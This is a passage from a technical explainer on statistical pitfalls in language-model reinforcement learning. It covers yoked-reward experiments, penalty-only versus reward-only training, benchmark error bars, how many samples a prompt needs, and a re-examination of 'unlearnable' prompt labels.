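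Choosing at random which animal has control does not remove the false difference of 5 units, because the timing will suit whichever animal is chosen. Testing more pairs only measures that difference more precisely.

Identical copies of a model avoid the problem because neither has traits that the other lacks. In the example, both would be hungry at the same time. The copies differ once they sample different answers, but only because of chance and the control that the experiment is meant to test. Two different models would not avoid the problem, since one might earn its rewards on prompts from which the other could learn nothing.

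### Yoked copies of a language model

Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, used copied rewards to ask whether a model's control over its rewards affects how fast it later learns something else. That question differs from how much of an apparent improvement is regression to the mean, but the design shows how to isolate the link between reward and output.

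In the first experiment, copies of Qwen3-0.6B played a game in which they answered A or B twice. Schulz had already trained the model to answer B and then A. In each of eight pairs, the contingent copy received a reward with probability 0.9 for answering B and then A, and 0.1 for any other sequence. The yoked copy received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answered. Both copies lost 0.2 for starting with B, to represent the effort of pressing a panel.

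The contingent copies gave the rewarded sequence in 4,039 of 4,096 plays, and the yoked copies gave it in 634. The yoked copies gave up a sequence they already knew, largely because of the cost, which they avoided in 2,369 plays by answering A twice.

Schulz then kept only the weights of each copy and trained it on a similar game with new answer symbols. He measured each copy's gain as its average score at six points during this training minus its score at the start. The contingent copies gained 4.02 points more than their yoked partners (95 per cent interval 2.76 to 5.16), and the difference was positive in all eight pairs. Both kinds of copy reached about the same final score, so control affected only how fast they learned.

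The result could mean that control helped the contingent copies or that its absence harmed the yoked ones. To test this, Schulz added reference copies that had learned nothing from rewards in the first game. In a new set of eight pairs, contingent copies gained 3.81 points more than the reference copies, and yoked copies gained 0.56 points more (interval −0.22 to 1.50). The lack of control therefore did little or no harm, whereas in the dogs that harm had accounted for the difference.

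Much of the benefit could have come from practice, since the contingent copies gave the rewarded sequence far more often. Schulz trained additional copies to imitate the contingent copies' answers without the individual rewards. These copies gained 3.35 points more than the reference copies, which is most of the 3.81-point benefit.

### The same answers for both copies

The second experiment gave both copies the same practice. Schulz wrote all the answers in advance, and both copies in each of 16 pairs trained on them in the same order. Each update contained eight answers, two of which were the sequence B, A, and two answers earned a reward. The contingent copy was always rewarded for the two B, A answers. Schulz chose the other copy's rewarded answers at random, so on average only one reward in four went to B, A. No answer was penalised. In the terms used here, the other copy's rewards were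 shuffled rather than yoked.

The copies then learned a new task that required three answers in a row, each chosen from three options. The contingent copies gained 8.67 points more (95 per cent interval 7.71 to 9.45), and again gained more in every pair. Since the answers and the number of rewards were the same, the difference must come from which answers earned the rewards.

It is less clear which consequence of that assignment mattered. The contingent copy's updates always favoured the same sequence, while the other copy's updates partly cancelled out. Schulz acknowledges that any training with a consistent direction might have the same benefit, and the results from the copies that learned by imitation in the first experiment suggest this too. The contingent copies also started the new task 2.92 points ahead. Subtracting each copy's starting score removes that lead, but a probability can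 also rise faster when it starts higher.

### Reading probabilities instead of sampling

Schulz could calculate the success rates directly instead of estimating them from sampled answers, because the first game has only four possible sequences and the model computes the probability of every token. If it gives B a probability of 0.9 and then A a probability of 0.8, the sequence BA has a probability of 0.72. With sampling, comparing two copies with success rates near 50 per cent would take about 5,000 answers from each to reduce the standard error of the difference to 1 percentage point.

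Measuring the probability again with the same weights gives the same value, apart from rounding, so the measurement has no regression to the mean. Chance still affected the earlier training, because each pair received its own random answers or rewards, so the experiment needed several pairs.

This method works only when a developer can list the successful outputs. So many different programs would pass the date function's test that a developer couldn't add up their probabilities. The method is easy to apply to a multiple-choice question if the model answers immediately, but if the model reasons first, the probability of each option depends on the reasoning it happened to sample, which reintroduces sampling error.

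Schulz's evidence comes from two small models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, that played artificial games and had only part of their weights trained. The models also already knew the rewarded sequence. Schulz suggests that a noisy grader might slow a model's later learning as well as its current training, because the grader's rewards depend less on the outputs. This remains a hypothesis, since the experiments compared only rewards that depended on the answers with rewards that did not. He proposes to test it in a real training run by assigning rewards at random for a growing share of the prompts.

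## Whether penalties work better than rewards

Regression to the mean makes penalties seem to work and rewards seem to fail, which led the flight instructor to trust screaming over praise. Several recent studies of language-model training also favour penalties, and *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that negative feedback is structurally superior to positive feedback. The main studies compare separately trained models, not each output with the next one, so they avoid the instructor's mistake.

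### Training on failures alone

The main evidence comes from Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*. If a right output earns +1 and a wrong one −1, the expected reward is the probability of being right minus the probability of being wrong. They trained one copy of a model only on its right outputs, to make right outputs more likely, and another only on its wrong outputs, to make wrong outputs less likely.

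They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 7,500 problems of the MATH training set, sampling eight outputs per problem. They then drew 256 outputs for each test problem to estimate the percentage of problems the model solves at least once in a given number of attempts. The table shows this percentage for one attempt and for 256.

| Training | MATH, 1 | MATH, 256 | AIME 2025, 1 | AIME 2025, 256 | AMC23, 1 | AMC23, 256 |
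|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| Rewards only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Penalties only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
| Penalties and one tenth of the reward | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

On a single attempt, training with penalties scored 1.6 points higher than training with rewards on MATH, and about that much lower on AMC23 and AIME 2025. Penalties had a clear advantage with 256 attempts, where the model trained only on rewards did worse than the untrained one. But penalties mostly preserved what the model could already do. Compared with the untrained model, they did not raise the 256-attempt score on MATH or AMC23, and the gain on AIME 2025 amounts to two of its 30 problems.

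Penalties did better on a second model, Qwen3-4B, which Zhu and colleagues trained with its reasoning mode switched off. With one attempt per problem, it scored 94.0 per cent on MATH after training with penalties alone and 93.9 after GRPO. Before this training, the model scored 94.5 with its reasoning mode on, so the training mainly recovered an existing ability. Rewards alone did not recover it, and they made the model worse on MATH and AMC23.

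### Where the probability goes

A penalty lowers the probability of one output, so the probability of others must rise. The model computes its probabilities from scores called logits, by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. If the model gives answer y and receives a penalty of −1, one REINFORCE update with learning rate η changes the logits as follows:

penalised answer y: −η(1 − π(y))

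any other answer v: +η π(v)

Zhu and colleagues derive the same pattern for single tokens, with an extra factor that is the same for every token. They conclude that a penalty hardly affects a token whose probability is close to 1, so ordinary grammar survives even when it appears in wrong answers. They also conclude that other tokens gain in proportion to their current probability, so the model moves towards alternatives that were already likely, and that the updates stop once the model no longer makes mistakes.

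Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. The right answer has probability 0.2, wrong answer A has 0.7 and wrong answer B has 0.1. The learning rate is 1, far higher than in practice, to make the changes visible.

| Output and feedback | Logit of right answer | Logit of A | Logit of B | New probability of right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, penalty | +0.2 | −0.3 | +0.1 | 0.28 |
| B, penalty | +0.2 | +0.7 | −0.9 | 0.14 |
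| Right answer, reward | +0.8 | −0.7 | −0.1 | 0.50 |

Penalising A works as Zhu and colleagues describe. The probability of A falls from 0.70 to 0.59. The right answer gains three times as much of the freed probability as B does, because it started out twice as likely as B and its logit also rises more.

Penalising B, a wrong answer, makes the right answer less likely. The logit of A rises so much that its probability goes from 0.70 to 0.83, and both other answers become less likely. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect and finds that it is worse when the penalised output was less likely. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduces it in a simple classifier, so it is not specific to language. The proofs in *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) and *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) also show that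 the likeliest remaining tokens get most of the benefit of a penalty.

A penalty can therefore spread the model's probability more widely or concentrate it. Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found both effects in a real model. They measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many tokens. Stronger penalties on likely tokens raised entropy, and stronger penalties on unlikely ones lowered it.

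A wrong answer may also contain text that belongs in a right one, such as the correct lines of a date function that fails. *ResRL* (2026) reduces the penalty on tokens that resemble those in right answers, and reports 9.4 per cent higher average accuracy in mathematics than with penalties alone.

### The same average update

In the example, the model gives answer A seven times as often as B, so the helpful penalty is seven times as common as the other. Weighting each penalty by its frequency gives average logit changes of +0.16 for the right answer, −0.14 for A and −0.02 for B. The reward occurs 20 per cent of the time, and weighting it the same way gives the same average changes.

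This holds in general because rewards of 1 and 0 differ from rewards of 0 and −1 only by a constant baseline. Unequal weights only multiply the expected update by a positive factor, as GRPO's credit does, so Zhu and colleagues' weighted version has the same average direction.

Rewards and penalties must therefore differ in something other than the average direction of one update, and sampling noise is a likely candidate. Suppose a model always solves a prompt and uses two sound methods equally often. Penalties alone cause no updates, because nothing fails, while rewards alone reinforce whichever method the model happened to use. With a learning rate of 0.1, one reward raises that method's probability from 0.5 to 0.525, so it is slightly more likely to earn the next reward too. These steps average zero, but they accumulate. After 100 rewards, a drift of one standard deviation would make one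 method about two and a half times as common as the other. Over a long run the model could lose one method by chance, which would do little harm when it gets one attempt at a problem but more when it gets 256.

*Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* (2026) proves that reward-weighted training converges to the best answer in a simple choice problem. The proof uses the average update over infinitely many samples, which removes sampling noise. Real training also includes clipping and repeated updates on the same outputs, which can affect rewards and penalties differently.

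### Training on successes alone

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) found in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* that rewards alone can do nearly as well as GRPO. They tested RAFT, which draws several outputs per prompt, discards the wrong ones and trains the model to imitate the rest. Their improved version, RAFT++, adds clipping and a correction for outputs drawn before the latest updates. The table gives the average accuracy of single outputs on three mathematics benchmarks.

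| Method | Outputs used | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) | Llama-3.2-3B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | Right ones | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | Right ones | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Reinforce | All, with rewards of +1 and −1 | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| GRPO | All, with the group average as baseline | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| Reinforce-Rej | Groups with both right and wrong outputs | 56.4 | 28.5 |

RAFT++ trailed GRPO by less than a point and beat Reinforce, which uses penalties at full strength, by 2.2 and 3.4 points. RAFT++ learned faster at first, but its progress slowed after about 100 iterations, once its entropy had dropped, and GRPO overtook it. When Xiong and colleagues let token probabilities rise further before clipping took effect, entropy stayed higher and later results improved. This is consistent with Zhu and colleagues' conclusion that training only on correct outputs reduces diversity,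 although Xiong and colleagues did not report success rates over many attempts.

Xiong and colleagues removed different groups of outputs from plain Reinforce's training to find out why it did worse. Dropping prompts whose outputs were all wrong helped a lot, while dropping those whose outputs were all right made little difference. Reinforce-Rej drops both. The researchers conclude that GRPO's advantage comes mainly from ignoring the all-wrong groups. But subtracting the group's average from each reward also cancels the updates from those groups, and that change alone did not improve Reinforce. Something else must also matter, perhaps the size of the updates from the remaining groups.

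### Replications with other models and tasks

Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison on three models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved with either rewards or penalties alone, though less than with both. A version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning got worse with either alone. Qwen3-8B-Base learned to guess answers without reasoning when it received only rewards, and eventually produced garbled text when it received only penalties. Penalties alone worked well only on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which Zhu and colleagues had also used.

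Giving penalties extra weight was more reliable. The weighted method of Zhu and colleagues beat DAPO on all three models, with average scores of 37.4 against 36.3, 45.3 against 44.1, and 60.9 against 60.1. Tang and colleagues varied the reward and penalty weights when training Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found that the ratio between the weights mattered more than their size. Training worked best when penalties had twice the weight of rewards.

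The weights also change how much each prompt counts, since DAPO divides advantages by the group's standard deviation. With the exact standard deviation and equal weights, prompts with success rates of 0.1 and 0.9 count equally. Doubling the penalties gives the easier prompt about 1.7 times the weight of the harder one. The gain could come from this emphasis on easier prompts rather than from penalties being inherently more effective than rewards.

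In *EAPO*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on open-ended medical questions, rewarding outputs that scored at or above their group's average and penalising the rest. Whether penalties or rewards worked better depended on the measure. On one dataset, penalties alone gave answers that overlapped more with the reference text than rewards alone did (0.194 against 0.147), but the answers from rewards alone did better with a language-model judge (0.783 against 0.544).

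On another medical dataset, Zeng and colleagues found that weighting penalties five times as heavily as rewards worked best. This gave an overlap score of 0.335 or 0.337, depending on the absolute weights, compared with 0.327 for penalties alone. That lead is smaller than the difference between two other runs that both weighted rewards five times as heavily as penalties, which scored 0.302 and 0.274.

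Penalties may work better in practice when a grader's rejections are more reliable than its approvals. A program that fails a public test is wrong, but one that passes may fail on other inputs. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, found that between 20 and 78 per cent of the outputs their graders accepted were wrong. Their method, NOPO, penalises only rejected outputs, in proportion to the share of the group that the grader accepted. If the grader rejects the whole group, NOPO makes no update, because the group contains no better output to move towards. Across five benchmarks in code, logic and mathematics, Qwen3-4B solved an average of 52.9 per cent of problems within 16 attempts after training with NOPO, compared with 48.9 per cent after GRPO.

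Xu and colleagues attribute the gain to not rewarding false approvals. This is doubtful because, by the argument above, penalising rejected outputs still moves the model on average towards everything the grader accepts, including wrong answers. At the start of training, NOPO's penalty for a rejected output equals GRPO's before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Two other features of NOPO could each explain the gain. It gives a prompt with an acceptance rate of 0.9 nine times the weight of one with a rate of 0.1, and its penalties weaken as an output becomes less likely.

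### Whether regression to the mean explains the results

Zhu and colleagues tested all the copies of a model on the same benchmark problems, with fresh outputs. They did not select the problems based on a model's recent failures, so regression to the mean could not have raised the score of the copy trained on penalties. Xiong and colleagues used the same kind of comparison, as did Tang and colleagues.

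The results don't fit regression either. Regression would make rewards look harmful, as in the two-answer example, but training with rewards alone raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH from 63.2 to 74.1 per cent with one attempt per problem.

Other differences between the runs could explain why penalties did well. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that each one-sided run trained on only part of every batch. If 63 per cent of the 8,192 outputs in a batch were right, rewards alone would use about 5,200 of them and penalties alone about 3,000. More data therefore can't explain the success of penalties, but the two sets also come from different problems. For example, the copy trained on rewards learns nothing from a problem on which all eight outputs fail.

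The learning rate may matter too. Zhu and colleagues used a rate of one millionth, and a rate that suits penalties may be too high or too low for rewards. When Xiong and colleagues tuned the learning rate and batch size for each method, rewards alone came close to GRPO. Zhu and colleagues' GRPO and PPO runs included a term that pulls the model back towards its earlier version, but their one-sided runs did not, so the comparison with GRPO does not isolate the effect of removing rewards.

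Scoring a model on 256 attempts favours methods that preserve diversity. For someone who uses only one answer, the results on Qwen2.5-Math-7B give little reason to prefer penalties over rewards.

The ranking also depends on when training stops. RAFT++ was ahead of GRPO early in training but later fell behind. Zhu and colleagues report that penalties alone lower performance after hundreds of updates. Tang and colleagues tested each model every five steps for 300 steps and reported the checkpoint with the best average on the test benchmarks, so luck can inflate those scores.

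### Evidence that would be open to the artefact

A training log that follows the same prompts would be much weaker evidence. Suppose a developer draws eight outputs per prompt, penalises the failures in one copy and rewards the successes in another, and neither copy learns anything. If success rates are evenly spread, prompts with at most two correct outputs have an average success rate of 12.5 per cent at first and 20 per cent on the next attempt. The average for prompts with at least six correct outputs falls from 87.5 to 80 per cent. A developer who followed the low-scoring prompts in the penalised copy and the high-scoring prompts in the rewarded copy would conclude that penalties help and rewards harm. Following the same sets of prompts in an untrained copy would show the same changes.

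Tang and colleagues' records are more like such a log than the benchmark averages are. For each question in AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, they noted whether accuracy rose or fell by more than 10 percentage points during training. If each accuracy comes from 32 outputs, a question with a constant success rate of 0.5 would appear to change by that much nearly 40 per cent of the time, equally often in either direction. These chance rises and falls roughly cancel out because they classified all the questions. They would not cancel out if only the questions with the lowest initial scores were included.

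## How many repeated samples an estimate needs

Averaging the rewards of several outputs for each prompt reduces how much of the score is due to luck, and so reduces regression to the mean. The number of outputs needed depends on what the developer wants to know. One output per prompt from each copy of a model can reveal a large average gain over 500 prompts, but it can take several hundred outputs to show that the success rate on a single prompt has risen by 10 percentage points.

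### Reliability with several samples

If a developer draws k independent outputs for a prompt, the chance variance of their average reward is 1/k of that of a single reward. The lasting differences between prompts stay the same. The reliability of the average is therefore

ρₖ = Var(p) / (Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)] / k)

Here p(1 − p) is the chance variance of one reward on a prompt with success rate p, and E averages it over the prompts. When success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, Var(p) is 1/12 and E[p(1 − p)] is 1/6, so ρₖ equals k/(k + 2). The table compares these values of ρₖ with those for two other sets of prompts from the discussion of reliability.

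| Samples per prompt | Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | Polarised, Beta(0.2, 0.2) | Spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.31 |
| 16 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.47 |
| 64 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.78 |

The prediction equation still holds, with the average reward in place of the single reward and ρₖ in place of ρ. In the evenly spread set, a prompt with one success in eight has an expected success rate of 0.5 + 0.8 × (0.125 − 0.5), or 0.2. After eight samples, the expected rate is a fifth of the way from the observed rate to the mean, compared with two thirds of the way after one sample.

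In the last column, which leaves out very easy and very hard prompts, a reliability of 0.80 takes about 70 samples per prompt.

### The error in an average gain

An average gain can be precise even when the scores of single prompts are unreliable, because luck also cancels out across prompts. Suppose the developer draws k fresh samples for each of n prompts from both the untrained and the trained copy. If the two copies have similar success rates, the variance of the estimated average gain is

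(Var(g) + 2E[p(1 − p)] / k) / n

where g is the true gain on a prompt. The second term is the chance in the outputs, and it has a factor of 2 because both copies contribute. For 500 evenly spread prompts, it adds 2.6 percentage points to the standard error at k = 1, 1.3 points at k = 4 and 0.6 points at k = 16.

With one output per prompt from each copy, the 4.7-point gain in the earlier example was only 1.7 standard errors and could easily have been chance. Four outputs per prompt would put the same gain at about 3.5 standard errors.

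The first term, Var(g), reflects the choice of prompts. If training helps on some prompts more than others, a different 500 would have a different average gain, and sampling more outputs per prompt can't reduce that uncertainty. If the true gains have a standard deviation of 20 points across prompts, this part of the standard error is 0.9 points. A developer who cares only about these 500 prompts can leave this term out.

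Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applied the same reasoning to language-model benchmarks when most published scores still had no error bars. He treats the questions as a random sample from a larger population and recommends comparing two models question by question. To detect a true difference δ between models A and B, a benchmark needs

n = (z₁ + z₂)² (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

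questions. Here ω² is the variance of the true differences, σ² is each model's average chance variance and K its number of answers per question. The first factor is 7.85 for a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

In an example with 198 questions, Miller calculates that sampling ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. He uses 1/9 for ω², but his assumptions of evenly spread success rates and a correlation of 0.5 between the models give 1/12, so the figures should be about 12.9 and 6.8. A model and its trained copy usually agree much more closely on which questions are hard, which makes ω² smaller and extra samples more useful. If the success rate rose equally on every question, ten answers per question would be enough to detect a difference of 3.6 points.

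K_A and K_B can differ, so a developer who compares many checkpoints with one untrained copy can sample that copy heavily and reuse the results. All the comparisons then share any error in the untrained copy's score. If that score is too low by chance, every checkpoint looks better than it is.

### More prompts or more samples

If the total number of outputs is fixed, the chance term is the same however the developer divides them among prompts, but the term for the choice of prompts shrinks as the number of prompts, n, grows. So when suitable prompts are freely available, the developer gets the most precise estimate of an average gain by using as many prompts as possible with one output each. To estimate the reliability as well, the developer needs two or more outputs for a few of the prompts.

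New prompts often do cost something, because someone has to write them and check the answers. If a new prompt costs as much as c outputs, the cheapest way to reach a given precision is to draw about

k = √(c × E[p(1 − p)] / Var(g))

outputs per prompt from each copy. With evenly spread success rates, true gains that vary by 10 points and a prompt that costs as much as six outputs, k is 10. With a fixed benchmark, such as a competition with 30 questions, more samples are the only option.

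Prompts also have to be independent for the formula to hold. The reading benchmark DROP has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several of the questions about it wrong. Miller found that the standard error on DROP was three times as large once he accounted for this. Ten variants of one date-function prompt likewise add much less information than ten different tasks.

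Wang (2025) measured the two terms in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, using millions of answers from many models. Chance in the answers usually contributes more to the error of a comparison than the choice of questions does, so repeated sampling can reduce that error a lot. On the 164 problems of HumanEval, two typical models need to differ by 11 points for a significant result if each answers every problem once and the analysis doesn't pair their results by problem. Pairing the results or averaging many answers lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

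The effect is even larger for closely related models. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, using the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The standard error from chance in the answers was about six times that from the choice of tasks. Averaging 36 answers per task would make the two errors equal and reduce the total standard error to about a quarter of its value with one answer per task. Further samples would then help little.

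Wang instead averaged the results of five consecutive checkpoints, which raised the difference between the runs from 1.7 to 3.5 standard errors. This is close to the increase the variance formula predicts for five samples. However, the result applies only to the average of those checkpoints.

With one answer per question, Wang's rule of thumb is that the standard error of the difference between two models is about √(μ(1 − μ)/n), where μ is the average success rate and n is the number of questions. With 500 questions and a success rate of 50 per cent, this is 2.2 percentage points. The variance formula gives the same result if the reliability is 0.5 and true gains hardly vary. If the reliability is 0.74, the median in the LeetCode measurements, the error is about 28 per cent smaller.

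Developers who rerun a whole benchmark a few times often use the standard deviation of the total scores as their error bar. Wang objects that this ignores the choice of questions, since every run uses the same ones, and a training curve has the same fault. It also uses the data inefficiently to estimate chance variation. With five runs of 100 questions at a success rate of 0.5, the variance estimated from the five totals is about 500 times as variable as one calculated from the spread of answers within each question.

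### Lower temperature and shared random draws

Lowering the temperature makes outputs more consistent, but Miller advises against doing so just to reduce noise. Suppose the success rates of prompts on a true-or-false test are spread evenly from 0 to 1 at temperature 1. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more probable answer, so prompts with a success rate above 0.5 always succeed and the rest always fail. The chance variance disappears, but the variance between prompts, which more samples per prompt can't reduce, triples from 1/12 to 1/4.

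Lowering the temperature to zero can also change the average score, which rises from 67 to 75 per cent if the success rates are spread evenly from one third to 1. Wang's measurements on CRUXEval, a test of understanding code, show the same trade-off. Most of the error came from chance in the answers at temperature 0.8 and from the choice of questions at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same.

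When comparing an updated model with the original, a developer can reduce the random variation in the score difference by making the two models' draws depend on each other. In *Scoring What Matters*, Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026) draw an output from the original model and reuse it as the updated model's output with a probability that depends on how likely each model was to produce it. If they don't reuse it, they draw the updated model's output from those that the update made more likely. Each model's outputs still follow its own distribution, but many pairs are identical, so their scores cancel exactly when subtracted.

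In three GRPO training runs, eight such draws per prompt gave an estimate as precise as 16 independent draws, and generation and scoring used 46 to 51 per cent fewer resources. Zhang and colleagues chose this comparison after completing the runs. The method helps less as training moves the two models further apart, because fewer outputs match.

### Judging single prompts

A developer who wants to estimate the success rate on one prompt needs more samples of that prompt. The standard error of the estimate is √(p(1 − p)/k), where p is the true success rate and k is the number of samples. For p = 0.5, that is 18 points with eight samples and 4.4 points with 128. Detecting a 10-point gain on that prompt 80 per cent of the time takes about 390 samples from each copy of the model. An average gain of 10 points over many prompts is easier to detect. With 500 prompts whose success rates are spread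 evenly between 0 and 1, it is nearly four standard errors even if each copy is sampled only once per prompt.

Training methods nevertheless often sort individual prompts by difficulty after 8 or 16 samples each. They may repeat hard prompts, drop them or give them extra weight. Researchers also use these difficulty labels to argue about what a model can learn.

Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, reported that a model fails to learn some hard prompts even though it sometimes earns a reward on them. Neither controlling the number of successful outputs per batch nor removing clipping and other limits on the updates helped. They also found that the gradients computed from right answers to these prompts were less similar to the gradients for the rest of the training data. They concluded that the model's internal representations of these prompts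 are flawed.

In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) re-examined this claim. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on 1,023 prompts from MATH, using GRPO with eight outputs per prompt and five random seeds. In a separate evaluation with 128 samples per prompt, 292 prompts had a success rate of 0.1 or lower, the original threshold for a hard prompt.

The original method excludes hard prompts on which the model never earned a reward, since it may be unable to solve them. The number of prompts left depends heavily on how strictly someone applies this rule.

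| Hard prompts excluded | Prompts left out of 292 |
|---|---|
| No reward in at least one of the five runs (the published rule) | 74 |
| No reward in one particular run | 145 to 150 |
| No success in the 128 samples | 181 |
| No reward in all five runs | 228 |

The published rule excluded 218 prompts, but the model solved 116 of them at least once in the 128 samples. Excluding those 116 is the same mistake as treating eight failures as proof that a prompt is impossible. A model that solves a prompt 1 per cent of the time has a 92 per cent chance of failing eight times in a row, but a 72 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts.

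Adding training runs makes the rule less accurate. Suppose each run draws 40 outputs for a prompt with a success rate of 5 per cent. Each run has a 13 per cent chance of producing no rewarded output, so the chance that at least one of five runs produces none is about 50 per cent. With 20 runs it is 94 per cent. The rule would then exclude nearly every such prompt, although the model can solve them all.

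### Disagreement without any training

Training runs may disagree about which prompts are hard largely because of sampling noise, rather than because they learned different things. Chakma and colleagues measured agreement between two sets of hard prompts by dividing the number of prompts in both sets by the number in at least one. With 32 samples per prompt, agreement was 0.751 between separately trained models and only 0.798 between two rounds of sampling from one fixed model.

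Most of the apparent difference between the training runs would have appeared even if their models had been identical. Resampling the same model produced a disagreement of 0.202, about 81 per cent of the 0.249 between runs. With 128 samples per prompt, the proportion was about 74 per cent, though this comes from a single pair of runs.

The labels change because a prompt near the threshold can fall on either side of it by luck. With N samples and a threshold of 0.1, a prompt counts as hard if it has at most 0.1 × N successes, which is none in 8 samples or up to 12 in 128. The binomial distribution gives the probability that a prompt with a given true success rate is labelled hard.

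| True success rate | Labelled hard with 8 samples | Labelled hard with 128 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 85% | nearly 100% |
| 0.05 | 66% | 99% |
| 0.10 | 43% | 48% |
| 0.20 | 17% | less than 1% |

Drawing more samples quickly settles the label of a prompt that is well away from the threshold, but the label of a prompt exactly on the threshold stays close to a coin toss however many samples the developer draws.

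If q(p) is the chance that a prompt with success rate p gets the label, two independent evaluations both label it with probability q², and at least one does so with probability 2q − q². Chakma and colleagues predict the agreement between two evaluations as

E[q²] / E[2q − q²]

averaged over the success rates of all the prompts. They estimate the distribution of those rates from the 128 samples after allowing for chance, because the raw averages look more spread out than the true rates.

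| Samples per prompt | Predicted agreement |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.73 |
| about 40 | 0.80 |
| 128 | 0.88 |
| 242 | 0.90 |
| 2,111 | 0.95 |

To test the method, agreement was predicted for 40 and 64 samples before the samples were drawn. The predictions were 0.813 and 0.840, and the measured values were 0.845 and 0.874, both within the intervals stated in advance. The last two rows of the table are less certain because they extrapolate beyond the 128 samples used to fit the model. Measured agreement was almost the same with 64 samples as with 128 (0.874 and 0.877), so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain.

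A few extra samples can reduce agreement. Predicted agreement is 0.742 for 10 samples and 0.723 for 19. It falls because both sample sizes allow one success, which is 10 per cent of 10 but about 5 per cent of 19, so the larger sample applies a stricter threshold even though it measures each prompt more precisely.

How a developer uses the samples also matters. Chakma and colleagues compared two rules for labelling a prompt hard, using 128 samples and the same threshold for both. One rule pools the samples into a single estimate, while the other splits them into four blocks of 32 and labels the prompt hard only if it meets the threshold in every block. Agreement was 0.877 for the pooled estimate and 0.791 for the blocks. A prompt with a success rate of 5 per cent meets the threshold in 93 per cent of blocks, but it does so in all four only 74 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent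 of the time when the samples are pooled.

These numbers apply to one small model, one dataset and one threshold. A dataset with few prompts near the threshold would need fewer samples. Chakma and colleagues limited answers to 1,024 tokens, while the original scripts allowed 5,120. Evaluating the same model with that higher limit changed the labels no more than repeating the evaluation did, but they did not repeat the training with the longer limit.

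### What remained after the re-examination

In the new runs, average reward on the prompts that Chen, He and Zhao called unlearnable rose by 0.042 per 100 training steps, compared with 0.112 for the prompts labelled learnable and 0.380 for the easy ones. The 95 per cent interval for the unlearnable prompts was 0.026 to 0.059, so their reward did rise. Regression to the mean after the original selection can't explain that rise, because all the outputs came from new runs. The averages may be somewhat distorted, because the training program stops recording prompts whose outputs all earn the same reward.

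Chakma and colleagues checked whether these prompts improved slowly simply because they produced fewer updates. These prompts contributed to an average of 2.14 steps per run, compared with 3.13 for the learnable prompts. But 35 of the 156 contributed at least as often as the average learnable prompt and still improved slowly, so a lack of updates can't fully explain the difference.

The evidence from gradients became weaker. In their comparison, Chen, He and Zhao average the gradients from each prompt's right answers. In Chakma and colleagues' data, with 200 samples per prompt, an easy prompt typically had 65 right answers to average and an "unlearnable" one had 8. An average of 8 gradients is noisier, and noise makes gradients look less alike even if the underlying gradients are equally similar.

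Before any correction, gradients from easy prompts were 2.33 times as similar to one another as gradients from unlearnable prompts. With 11 right answers for every prompt, the ratio was 1.54 (95 per cent interval 1.26 to 1.88). A difference still remains, but only 28 of the 71 unlearnable prompts had enough right answers to include, and those were probably the easier ones.

Unstable labels did not have a large effect on training either. Chakma and colleagues used two versions of the label to choose which prompts to remove before training models. One version discarded 5.0 per cent of the usable training signal and the other 27.6 per cent. Over five seeds each, accuracy on held-out prompts differed by less than one point between the two versions, though the experiment was too small to rule out a real difference of that size.

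### Pulling noisy averages towards the overall mean

When more samples are too expensive, a developer can improve the estimates for single prompts by using the results of the others. Shrinkage pulls each prompt's average towards the overall mean μ:

estimate = ρₖ × (prompt average) + (1 − ρₖ) × μ

This is another form of the prediction equation. Suppose the developer draws four samples for each prompt in the evenly spread set, where ρ₄ is 2/3. A prompt with no successes gets an estimate of 0.17 instead of 0, and a prompt with four successes gets 0.83 instead of 1.

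| Estimate of each prompt's success rate | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Overall mean of 0.5 for every prompt | 0.083 |
| The prompt's own average | 0.042 |
| Shrinkage | 0.028 |

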